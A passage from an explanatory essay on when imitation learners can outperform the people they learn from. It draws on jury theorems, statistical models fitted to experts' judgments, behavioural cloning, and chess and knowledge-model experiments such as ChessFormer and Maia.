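If three demonstrators score 50, 60 and 70, the imitator scores 60, because sampling from the mixture amounts to picking one of the three at random to answer each question. Each answer therefore draws on only one demonstrator, even though the training data contain the opinions of all three.

### Taking the most likely output

Suppose the system always gives the model's most likely output, called the arg-max, and breaks ties at random. By Proposition 2, the arg-max beats the best demonstrator if and only if sampling also does so at some temperature and all lower ones. This is because the average reward from sampling approaches that of the arg-max as the temperature falls towards zero. If the arg-max is strictly ahead of the best demonstrator, sampling at a low enough temperature must be ahead too.

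The arg-max works like a vote because the mixture averages the demonstrators' probabilities, though each demonstrator can split its vote among several answers. Suppose one demonstrator gives wrong answer A with probability 0.6, another gives wrong answer C with probability 0.6, and each gives the right answer with probability 0.4. In the mixture, A and C have probability 0.3 each and the right answer has 0.4, so the arg-max is right even though both demonstrators usually get the question wrong. A vote might therefore recover the answer even when every demonstrator misses a question, as with question 10 in the earlier ten-question example, provided that the demonstrators would sometimes have got it right and their mistakes differ.

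Proposition 3 applies this to a single demonstrator who knows the best output but is careless. With probability ρ they choose at random from all the outputs, and otherwise they choose the best one. Suppose ρ is 0.4 and there are ten legal moves, one of them best. The player chooses the best move deliberately 60% of the time and by luck another 4%, so the best move has a probability of 0.64 and each of the other nine has 0.04. Sampling from a perfect imitator's distribution also gives the best move 64% of the time, while taking the arg-max gives it every time. The arg-max is the best move for any ρ below 1, because random choices add equally to every move's probability and deliberate choices add only to the best move's.

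Real experts contradict themselves. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that specialists who graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease agreed with one another only 55.4% of the time. When the same specialist graded the same photograph later, the two grades agreed 70.7% of the time. This shows that a single expert's grades can contain some noise to remove, though not that the mistakes were random in the way Proposition 3 requires.

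In Proposition 4, each demonstrator is a specialist who gives the best output on their own share of the inputs and guesses at random on the rest. With three specialists, ten moves and equal shares, each plays the best move in (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or 40%, of positions. In any position, one specialist knows the best move and the other two guess, so the mixture gives that move a probability of 0.4 and every other move about 0.07. The arg-max therefore plays the best move in every position. The test only has to include inputs from at least two specialists' areas, since otherwise one specialist would already be perfect.

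### Temperature in the theorems and in practice

Language models apply temperature by raising each probability p to the power 1/T, which equals e^((log p)/T), and then rescaling. Zhang and colleagues leave out the logarithm and use e^(p/τ), where τ is their temperature. Both formulas approach the arg-max as the temperature goes to zero, so the propositions hold either way. But the same temperature can have opposite effects in the two formulas. For the careless chess player, a temperature of 0.5 in the usual formula raises the probability of the best move from 0.64 to about 0.97. In the paper's formula, it lowers the probability to about 0.27, and only temperatures below about 0.22 improve on the player.

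The theorems also treat an output as one choice, like a chess move, while a language model applies the temperature to one token at a time. Suppose 60% of answers begin with one word and split equally between two endings, and the other 40% are identical and begin with another word. The most common answer has a probability of 0.4. But a system that takes the most likely token at each step starts with the more common first word, so it produces an answer with a probability of only 0.3. So for long answers, a temperature near zero doesn't necessarily give the answer that would win a vote on whole answers.

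### How much data a vote needs

The assumption of unlimited data matters more when few demonstrators know the best move in a given position. Suppose there are a hundred specialists, each of whom knows 1% of positions and guesses among ten moves in the rest. The best move then has a probability of 0.109, and each of the others has 0.099. Proposition 4 still guarantees perfect play with unlimited data, but a learner that simply counted moves would need roughly 8,000 examples of the same position before the best move was reliably ahead of even one particular alternative. For the careless player, who chooses the best move with probability 0.64 and each of the others with probability 0.04, twenty examples would usually be enough.

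A model can reduce this need by pooling similar inputs. Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits after changing many of the training labels to wrong ones. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and only 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Each image kept the same label throughout training, so the network couldn't average several opinions about one image and had to learn from other images that looked alike. With 80% of labels wrong, images of a given digit still had the right label 20% of the time and each wrong label about 9% of the time, so the right label was clearly the most common. At 90% wrong, all ten labels would be equally common and the network would have nothing to learn from them. Guan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's accuracy doesn't limit the network "provided the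 teacher's errors are random".

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem showing that a majority vote can be more accurate than the individual voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives its assumptions: the voters choose between two options, each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward one as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties).

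With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are, which has a probability of 0.6³ = 0.216, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The total is 0.648. The general formula, which Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, use as their starting point, is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over all m > n/2

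where n is the number of voters, m is the number who are right and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of n. Five voters give 0.683, and 101 give about 0.98. If p is below one half, the same arithmetic works against the group. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time have a majority that is right only 35.2% of the time, and for five voters the figure is 31.7%.

Sampling once from a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 is like asking one juror drawn at random from the mixture. Taking the arg-max is like taking the verdict of an unlimited jury drawn the same way. This is why switching from sampling to the arg-max can raise accuracy from 64% to 100%. It also means that, apart from ties, the arg-max is either always right or always wrong on any one question.

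When there are more than two options, the right answer can win without a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 result by Christian List and Robert Goodin, who showed that a large group of independent voters will almost certainly pick the right answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than any particular wrong one. This is how the three chess specialists can succeed with only 40% of the vote.

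### When the demonstrators share an error

Suppose that 60% of demonstrators hold the same false belief and the other 40% know the truth. Plain sampling gives the right answer 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 31%, and lowering it to 0.1 reduces it to under 2%. The arg-max is always wrong. A vote among specialists can also fail if those who don't know the answer agree on a mistake instead of guessing. Suppose three specialists each know the best move in a different third of positions, and the two who don't know it always choose the same tempting bad move. Each specialist then plays the best move in a third of positions, but the arg-max never plays it.

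Voters can make the same mistakes without influencing one another. Jurors who never speak to each other may all believe the same dishonest witness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, language, concepts and methods among the common causes that make people right or wrong together. Such causes presumably also affect people whose writing ends up in training data, since many of them learned from the same textbooks.

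We therefore can't tell from the demonstrators' average accuracy whether a vote will help. In each case below, the questions have two options and the demonstrators are right 60% of the time on average.

| How the mistakes are distributed | Average demonstrator | Arg-max of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of demonstrators are right on every question | 60% | 100% |
| 70% are right on three quarters of questions, 30% on the rest | 60% | 75% |
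| 90% are right on two fifths of questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 40% |

The arg-max's accuracy equals the share of questions on which the right answer is the most popular. The middle case meets the conditions of a more realistic jury theorem that the encyclopedia attributes to Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. The theorem allows some questions to mislead most people, as long as misleading questions are no more common than equally helpful ones. Under this condition, larger groups are more accurate, but even a group of unlimited size can be wrong. In the last case, misleading questions are more common, and the vote does worse than the average person.

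Braha and de Aguiar study voters who copy each other. A few stubborn voters never change their minds, while everyone else repeatedly either keeps their opinion or adopts the opinion of someone chosen at random. If three stubborn voters are right and two are wrong, an individual is right 60% of the time. According to their formula, the majority of an unlimited population of copiers is right 68.75% of the time, only slightly more often than the majority of five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. A model trained on a million web pages may have a similar problem if most of the pages repeat a handful of sources.

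### Three ways to outperform the demonstrators

Proposition 1 depends on every demonstrator being equally likely to supply the output for a given input. Zhang and colleagues noted that dropping this assumption might make transcendence possible without lowering the temperature, but left the analysis for later. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) continues that analysis and describes three ways a model might outperform its demonstrators.

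| Mode | Do all demonstrators face the same inputs? | Do the test inputs occur in training? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Yes | Yes | Cancels out scattered mistakes |
| Selection | No | Yes | Follows whoever usually handles such inputs |
| Generalization | Not necessarily | No | Combines knowledge from several demonstrators |

Denoising keeps the assumptions of Proposition 1, so it has to change the sampling, for example by lowering the temperature. All the examples so far are cases of denoising. This includes the chess specialists, because each specialist was equally likely to supply a move in any position. Selection drops the assumption that all demonstrators face the same inputs, and generalization drops the assumption that test inputs also occur in training.

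For selection, let g(i|x) be the probability that an example with input x came from demonstrator i. The mixture now weights each demonstrator by this probability instead of giving everyone an equal share. Theorem 2.1 covers two demonstrators, a and b, whose average rewards on input x are r_a(x) and r_b(x). A perfect imitator sampled unchanged can beat both of them only if

Eₓ[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

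In other words, the demonstrators must tend to supply more of the data on the inputs where they are better. The proof compares the imitator with each demonstrator. The imitator differs from a only when it answers as b would, so its advantage over a is Eₓ[g(b|x)(r_b(x) − r_a(x))]. Similarly, its advantage over b is Eₓ[g(a|x)(r_a(x) − r_b(x))]. If both advantages are positive, so is their sum, which is the expression in the theorem. When a and b are equally likely to supply each example, the expression is zero, so an imitator sampled unchanged can't beat both, consistent with Proposition 1.

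If a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions. If each writes half of the text in each field, the imitator also scores 60%. But if each writes 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, without any change in temperature. It then beats both people on the whole test, although the doctor is still better at medicine and the lawyer at law.

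The condition in Theorem 2.1 is necessary but not sufficient. In this example, the expression equals 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If instead one person answers 90% of questions correctly in both fields and writes 80% of the text, while the other answers 30% correctly and writes the rest, the expression is again 0.36 and the imitator again scores 78%, but the better person scores 90%. For selection to succeed, each demonstrator needs to be better than the other on some questions, and the data have to reflect this strongly enough.

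Selection in who writes about a topic can help with shared errors. If most people hold the same false belief about a legal question but rarely write about it, while lawyers often do, the right answer may still be the most common one in the data. But if the people who hold the false belief write about the question more than the lawyers do, the model will learn their mistake.

### Answers that no demonstrator had

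Denoising and selection can only promote answers that at least one demonstrator already gives. On an input that occurs in training, a perfect imitator's probability for each answer is a weighted average of the demonstrators' probabilities. If no demonstrator gives an answer, its probability is zero, and no temperature can raise it. With ten possible answers, the most likely one must have a probability of at least 0.1, so at least one demonstrator must give it at least as often as a random guesser would.

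Generalization avoids this restriction because it concerns inputs that no demonstrator answered in the training data. The learner has no average to copy, so its output depends on how it extends what it knows. Suppose one demonstrator knows who wrote a certain film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither can say which award the film's writer won, but a model that has learned both facts might be able to.

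Abreu and colleagues explain why a learner might acquire this ability instead of just memorising its examples. Suppose there are 1,000 single facts, and demonstrators also answer 5,000 two-step questions for which they personally know both facts. A learner could store all 5,000 answers in a table, or it could store the 1,000 facts and a rule for looking up one and then the other. If the rule takes less space than 4,000 table entries, the second solution is simpler, and it also answers two-step questions whose facts come from different people. They assume that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, but their theorem-style analysis does not prove this for real language models. In their experiments, generalization was harder to achieve than denoising or selection.

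The problem becomes easier if the model writes out the intermediate step, naming the film's writer before the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that the model can then select answers instead of generalizing, because at least one demonstrator knows the answer to each step. The final answer can still be one that no demonstrator could have given alone.

This is a modest kind of novelty, because the two demonstrators could have answered the question about the award by talking to each other. Abreu and colleagues use the term "skill discovery" for reaching a scientific idea that no combination of the demonstrators' knowledge contains, and they leave it outside their framework. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise.

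## Statistical models that outperform the people they were fitted to

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple formula can learn from an expert's judgments alone and then predict better than the expert. The proof in the previous section for a single careless demonstrator assumes that the mistakes are random. The psychologists studied real experts, whose mistakes may not be, and compared the formulas with diagnoses, grades and bankruptcies. The method is known as judgmental bootstrapping. (In statistics, "bootstrapping" usually means an unrelated technique of resampling data.)

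### Replacing a judge with a formula

Suppose an admissions officer rates 100 applicants after seeing a test score, a grade average and a score for their letters of recommendation. Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. A linear regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the officer's ratings:

predicted rating = b₀ + b₁ × test score + b₂ × grades + b₃ × letters

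The college can then use the formula instead of the officer to rate new applicants. The regression uses no data on how students did later. But a tired or distracted officer may give different ratings to two applicants with the same cues, while the formula always gives them the same one. That rating is an estimate of the officer's average for those cues. Using it removes the noise in individual ratings, much as taking a language model's most likely answer removes the noise of sampling.

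Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) proposed the method for situations where outcomes are hard to collect. His example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who must judge from telephone interviews which callers are in danger, and who only occasionally learns what happened to them. But to test the method, he needed a task with known outcomes.

### Twenty-nine clinicians

Goldberg used the records of 861 psychiatric patients with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings and measured accuracy by the correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

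The typical clinician scored .28 and the typical formula .31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 beat the clinician they were fitted to. Formulas fitted to only a tenth of the patients still beat the clinicians on the remaining patients 72% of the time. The diagnoses were themselves human judgments, but they came from the patients' hospitals and clinics, not from the 29 clinicians.

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings scored .35, higher than the typical formula. A formula fitted to this average scored .33, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The best clinician scored .39, above both the average and the typical formula. The best formula scored .43, higher than every clinician, but Goldberg could not reliably identify it without the diagnoses using either of the two indicators he tried.

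### When the formula wins

Whether a formula beats its judge depends on four correlations, which the table gives for the typical clinician.

| Symbol | Correlation between | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ | The outcome and the best linear formula for predicting it | .46 |
| Rₛ | The judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them | .77 |
| G | The predictions of these two formulas | .68 |
| C | What the first formula misses in the outcome and what the second misses in the ratings | .08 |

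The accuracy of the judge and of the judge's formula are then

judge = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

formula = G Rₑ

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from replacing the judge:

gain = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the benefit of following the judge's weights every time. For the typical clinician it is .68 × .46 × .23, or about .072. The second term is the loss from discarding valid judgment that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores matter only in combination. It is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .046. The net gain is .026, close to the .028 that Goldberg reports from unrounded figures. So the clinicians had some skill that the formula lost, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy by more than that skill raised it.

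A formula fitted to a clinician's ratings removes the clinician's inconsistency but keeps the errors in the clinician's weights, and collecting more ratings won't correct them. The formula's accuracy is G times Rₑ, which for the typical clinician makes it only 68% as accurate as the best linear formula for the diagnoses. Replacing the typical clinician with the fitted formula raised accuracy from .28 to .31, closing about a sixth of the gap to the best linear formula's .46. Goldberg quotes a warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too.

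*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a more extreme case. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated the overall severity. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, so a formula that copied them would have had little predictive accuracy to preserve. But a regression of survival on the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. The doctors had noticed the right features but combined them badly, and discovering this required data on how long the patients lived.

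### How much of the expert the formula needs

Dawes compared several kinds of formula across five studies. In the table, "copy" is the average accuracy of formulas fitted to the judges, and the last column gives the accuracy of a regression fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Task | Judge | Copy | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
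| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

The models fitted to the judges were more accurate than the judges in all five studies, and the formulas fitted to outcomes were more accurate than those models in all four studies that tested them on new cases. In the Illinois study, accuracy was .33 for the judges, .50 for the models fitted to them, and .57 for the formula fitted to outcomes. So when judges are very erratic, removing the noise from their judgments can improve accuracy more than correcting how they weigh the evidence.

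The columns for random and equal weights complicate the usual explanation. If a copy succeeds because it preserves an expert's policy, the expert's weights ought to be better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan therefore generated 10,000 formulas with random weights for each study. They fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. On average, these formulas did about as well as the copies, and formulas with equal weights did better than the copies every time. (They had first put the cues on a common scale, since otherwise a test score in the hundreds would swamp a grade average of 3.5.)

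So the copies mostly needed to learn from the judges which cues to use and in which direction. The values of the ellipses are a partial exception, because there the copies did beat random weights. The result for the graduate students is less reliable than the others because the admissions committee's score of .19 is based on only 23 students. A formula can still learn from a person's judgments and outperform that person, but these results weaken the idea that it succeeds by extracting subtle expertise.

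Equal weights beat the weights fitted to outcomes in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Dawes explains that a regression needs perhaps 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights are reliable enough to beat equal weights on new cases. The Illinois data had 90 students and 10 cues, or nine students per cue. Outcomes add information that imitation cannot supply, but a small sample may not be enough to make use of it.

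A formula can use only the cues people give it. Goldberg leaves the search for new cues to people, and Dawes thinks experts are much better at knowing what to look for than at combining what they find. These studies are good evidence that imitation can remove a single expert's noise. But in each study people had already chosen the information and the kind of answer required, so the results can't show that an imitator would find a solution nobody had thought of.

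### The usual size of the gain

Reviews of this research mostly favour the formulas. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, found that the formulas forecast more accurately than unaided experts in eight of eleven comparisons and less accurately in one. Camerer and Johnson (1991), in *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment*, asked how experts can "know so much and predict so badly". According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they reviewed predictions of complicated outcomes, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, from observable variables.

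Cunningham, citing Camerer and Johnson, says that regressions beat experts who judge from a small number of cues. He points out that these problems have fewer cues than cases, and that computers took another 70 years to catch up with people at many other kinds of judgment. A language model's input is far larger than 11 test scores, so the size of the gain in these studies is weak evidence of how much a language model would gain.

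*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a larger meta-analysis, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from medical diagnosis to weather forecasting. On average, the formula's correlation with the outcome was .07 higher than the judge's, with a 95% confidence interval from .01 to .13. The average gain was .12 over novices, most of them students, but only .03 over experts, with an interval from −.07 to .10, so formulas fitted to experts may on average be no better than the experts themselves.

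Kaufmann and Wittmann say the formulas were more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks. The rounded results they list for each task are somewhat less favourable, with 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses. By my calculation, the median gain is .04.

They also estimated a gain of .23 after correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. That analysis used fewer tasks, and they caution that the two estimates aren't directly comparable. In the corrected analysis, experts gained more than novices (.22 versus .17), the reverse of the earlier result, so it seems unsafe to conclude that the method helps novices more.

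The results can also depend on how a researcher prepares the cues. Dawes discusses a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. This was the only published case Dawes knew of in which such formulas failed to beat the people they were fitted to. But some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When Goldberg rescaled them and fitted the formulas again, 72% of the formulas beat their officers. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly without being fitted to anyone's judgments.

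### The clean-up effect

Around 1990, machine learning researchers saw a similar improvement when they copied people's skill at controlling machines. In behavioural cloning, a computer records what a person does in each situation and learns rules for choosing the same actions. Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie (1990) reported that this process could remove human errors, a result known as the "clean-up effect". Bratko (1997) defines the effect as a clone outperforming the person it copies, and lists their work on balancing a pole among the early experiments.

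*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes a 1992 experiment with a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off through two turns to landing, and the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. Because the pilots had different styles, the researchers built a separate autopilot from each one's data. They divided the flight into seven stages and used a program called C4.5 to learn four decision trees (sets of nested if-then rules) for each stage, one each for the elevator, rollers, thrust and flaps. One pilot's take-off rule, for example, was to pull back hard on the stick once the plane was moving, until the nose had risen by more than 4 degrees.

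The pilots' logs contained many stray actions and corrections after lapses of attention. C4.5 can prune a tree by removing branches that account for only a few examples. Suppose a pilot pulled back on the stick in 45 of 50 similar situations and pushed it forward in the other five by mistake. A tree with enough branches could reproduce all five mistakes, while a pruned tree would pull back every time. Pruning thus acts like a majority vote among one person's actions. Bain and Sammut credit it with removing the pilots' inconsistencies and producing an autopilot that flew "very smoothly".

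However, some of the smoothness came from the researchers programming the autopilot to average its recent control settings so that the controls would move gradually. They also pruned the trees further, testing them in the simulator until they could no longer fly the plane, to find the smallest tree that still worked. The simulator therefore acted as an evaluator, so the result doesn't come from imitation alone. Goldberg's formulas are cleaner evidence in this respect, because he fitted them without using the diagnoses.

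The clones had rules linking situations to actions, but no representation of what the pilot was trying to achieve. According to Bain and Sammut, a clone could fail entirely in situations outside the range of its training data. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, also report that copying actions directly often produces brittle controllers. They had more success when the computer learned the operator's path and the machine's response to its controls separately.

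## Chess and knowledge models trained on teachers of known skill

Goldberg's formulas used only eleven numbers, and the flight autopilots relied partly on a simulator. To test whether a neural network can outperform its teachers by imitation alone, researchers need to know how good the teachers are and keep all other feedback out of training. Chess allows this because players have ratings. Researchers can also invent the teachers and everything they know.

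### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their theorems on games that people had played on Lichess, a free chess website, between January and October 2023. From about a billion games they made three training sets, limited to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and named the resulting networks ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. (The paper *Chessformer* describes a different system.) Each was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 50 million weights. It learned to predict the next character of a game written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text included the moves and the final result but not the players' ratings, the rules or the board positions, so the network had to infer from the moves where the pieces stood.

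A chess rating estimates a player's strength from game results. By the usual formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points, and one rated 500 points above can expect about 95%.

The researchers rated the networks against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable levels. They first had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against programs of known rating, which put the three levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

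At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most likely character, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached about 1500. ChessFormer 1500 played at roughly the level of the best players in its data. The first two networks passed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theorems predict. ChessFormer 1000 passed its cap by about 500 points, enough to win nearly every game against a player rated 1000.

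The size of the 450-point lead is uncertain for two reasons, though neither comes close to cancelling it. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers rate ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. All three opponents were also stronger than the networks. In 100 games, a player rated 1500 can expect about 12 points against level 3 and about 2 against level 5, so the ratings depend mostly on the games against level 1.

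### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature against Stockfish level 1. For each of its moves (about 38 per game), they sampled 100 alternative moves from the same network at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the probability of winning after each move. The table also shows how often the network's move was among those Stockfish ranked highest.

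| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Best move | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was small in most positions but over 5 points in a few. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and every move but one loses a lot of material. At a temperature of 1, the network sometimes plays one of the losing moves. As the temperature falls, it plays the move that avoids the loss more consistently.

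This fits the idea that the network's output works like a vote. Weak players often play sensibly for twenty moves and then blunder, but they blunder at different points. The vote removes many of these blunders, and a single one can decide a game. It is only roughly a vote on moves, because the network writes N for "knight" before it writes the destination, so a low temperature selects the most popular kind of move first. Some of the improvement in rating may also have come from fewer illegal moves, which the table doesn't show.

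Even at the lowest temperature, the network missed Stockfish's preferred move 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues put the average Lichess player at around 1500, so the network played like an average member who rarely has a lapse. They say the experiment shows "just denoising of errors" and is no evidence of new abstract reasoning. The result refutes the claim that an imitator can't outperform everyone it learned from, but all of the network's moves are well within the range of ordinary human play.

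The experiment also doesn't test Tom Shlomi's suggestion, from the debate about Yudkowsky's post, that a model might play superhuman chess if its prompt gave the result as a White win. ChessFormer's game records give the result after the last move, so the network never learned to choose moves based on a known result. Zhang and colleagues mention conditioning on a good outcome as another possible way to surpass the demonstrators, and cite earlier work on it, but didn't try it.

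### Why the strongest teachers gave no gain

Zhang and colleagues think ChessFormer 1500 failed to exceed its cap because its training data were less diverse. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If stronger players mostly agree and tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them would correct few errors.

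They measured diversity by the entropy of the players' moves in a position:

H = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ L

Here p is the share of players who chose a given move, the sum runs over all the moves, and L is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. If there are 32 legal moves and the players split evenly between two of them, H is 1/5, or 0.2. The average H fell as the cap on the set rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

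The explanation predicts this order, but the support is weak. There are only three data sets, and the players' skill rises as their diversity falls, so the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and diversity. The researchers could calculate entropy only for positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. That left about 3,000 positions per set, nearly all from the opening, the early middlegame and the endgame, while many decisive blunders presumably happen in middlegame positions that occur only once. Entropy also doesn't distinguish a split between two good openings from a split between a good move and a blunder, though a vote can improve play only in the second case.

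Another possible explanation is that a network of this size, without the board position as input, can't play much better than 1500 whatever its training data. All three networks finished near that rating, even though the third trained on the same kinds of games as the other two and also on games by stronger players. Training the same network on games by players rated 2000 would help decide between the explanations.

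A small simulation gives more direct evidence for the role of diversity. Zhang and colleagues created five artificial experts who sorted points into ten classes, each using a randomly distorted version of the correct rule. A simple model trained on 10,000 of their labels beat the best expert when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. But voting works best when errors are random, as they were in this simulation.

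### The Maia networks

The idea for ChessFormer came from an earlier project, Maia. According to Maia Chess, Maia's developers trained nine networks to predict human moves, each on players from a single 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Each network learned from about 12 million games. Unlike ChessFormer, Maia receives the position on the board. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Maia plays the move it rates as most likely for a human, without searching through possible continuations. Always choosing the most likely move is equivalent to a temperature of zero.

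Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

Maia 1100's ratings support this. Its Lichess profile page lists it at 1520 in bullet (the fastest games), 1530 in rapid and 1576 in classical. Another copy of the profile gives its blitz rating as 1459, and *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it as 1487. The lowest of these ratings is 260 points above the top of its band.

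Maia 1900's Lichess profile, by contrast, shows a rapid rating between 1751 and 1761, about 140 points below the bottom of its band. This contradicts the statement that every Maia plays above its band, at least for the dates of these profiles. The two networks were trained on players 800 points apart, but their own rapid ratings differ by only about 225 points.

The ChessFormer pattern recurs in a different kind of network: imitators of weak players become much stronger than their teachers, while imitators of stronger players improve on theirs only slightly or even fall below them. Maia 1900 also shows that a network without search can get well past 1500, so ChessFormer's level isn't a general limit for imitators. A perfect imitator that always played the most popular move would probably not be weaker than its teachers, but strong players choose many of their moves by calculating several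 turns ahead, and a network that processes the position once probably can't reproduce all of that. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) found that adding search makes Maia much stronger, but the resulting system no longer relies on imitation alone.

Maia also shows which errors a vote among players would not remove. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. In one position, the networks predict that people keep playing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of around 1500. A network trained on weaker players will play it too, because it is their most popular move in that position.

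### How far to trust the ratings

A rating is only meaningful relative to the opponents, so 1500 among bots may not equal 1500 among people. Lichess's normal pairing system doesn't match people with bots, so anyone who wants to play a bot has to find and challenge it. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* raises this problem about a different chess network, which had played over 95% of its rated games against other bots. Maia's profiles do show games against human accounts, but these people chose to play a bot and may not be typical.

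The ChessFormer ratings have the same problem, because Zhang and colleagues used three of the Maia bots to rate Stockfish. If the Maia ratings were 200 points too high, the ChessFormer ratings would be too high by about as much. ChessFormer 1000 would still be well above its cap, but ChessFormer 1300 would only just match its own. The comparison between temperatures is more reliable, because the same network played the same opponents each time.

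The choice of teachers matters more for the question of superhuman performance. A rating cap of 1000 or 1300 is below the Lichess average, so millions of people already play better and know enough to correct these players' mistakes. None of these experiments trained a network on the world's best players. Judging by ChessFormer 1500 and Maia 1900, a vote among grandmasters would gain much less than a vote among beginners, though a larger network might do better.

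### Simulated experts

Abreu and colleagues avoided the problem of measuring skill by inventing the experts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace every name with a made-up one. The result was about 25,000 people, places and other items, connected by 54,500 facts such as "Glimmerhold's place of death is Galadron Abyss." A pretrained language model can't have seen these facts, so everything it learns about them must come from the experts.

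In the first experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts. For each fact an expert didn't know, it believed a randomly chosen wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person or country. The experts then "wrote" 10 million short paragraphs in fixed sentence patterns. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the paragraphs and asked it to complete each fact.

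With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right when it gave its most likely answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. Arithmetic shows why the number of experts matters. Suppose wrong answers never coincide, the most common answer wins, and ties are broken at random. Three such experts would be right 23% of the time, and ten would be right 65% of the time. A hundred would almost never be wrong, because about 20 of them would give the right answer and no two of the others would agree.

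That assumption is also the design's weakness. The researchers drew each expert's errors independently, so each added expert scattered the errors further. If 30 of the 100 had shared one false belief, as real people often do, they would have outvoted the 20 who knew the truth.

### Experts who write about what they know

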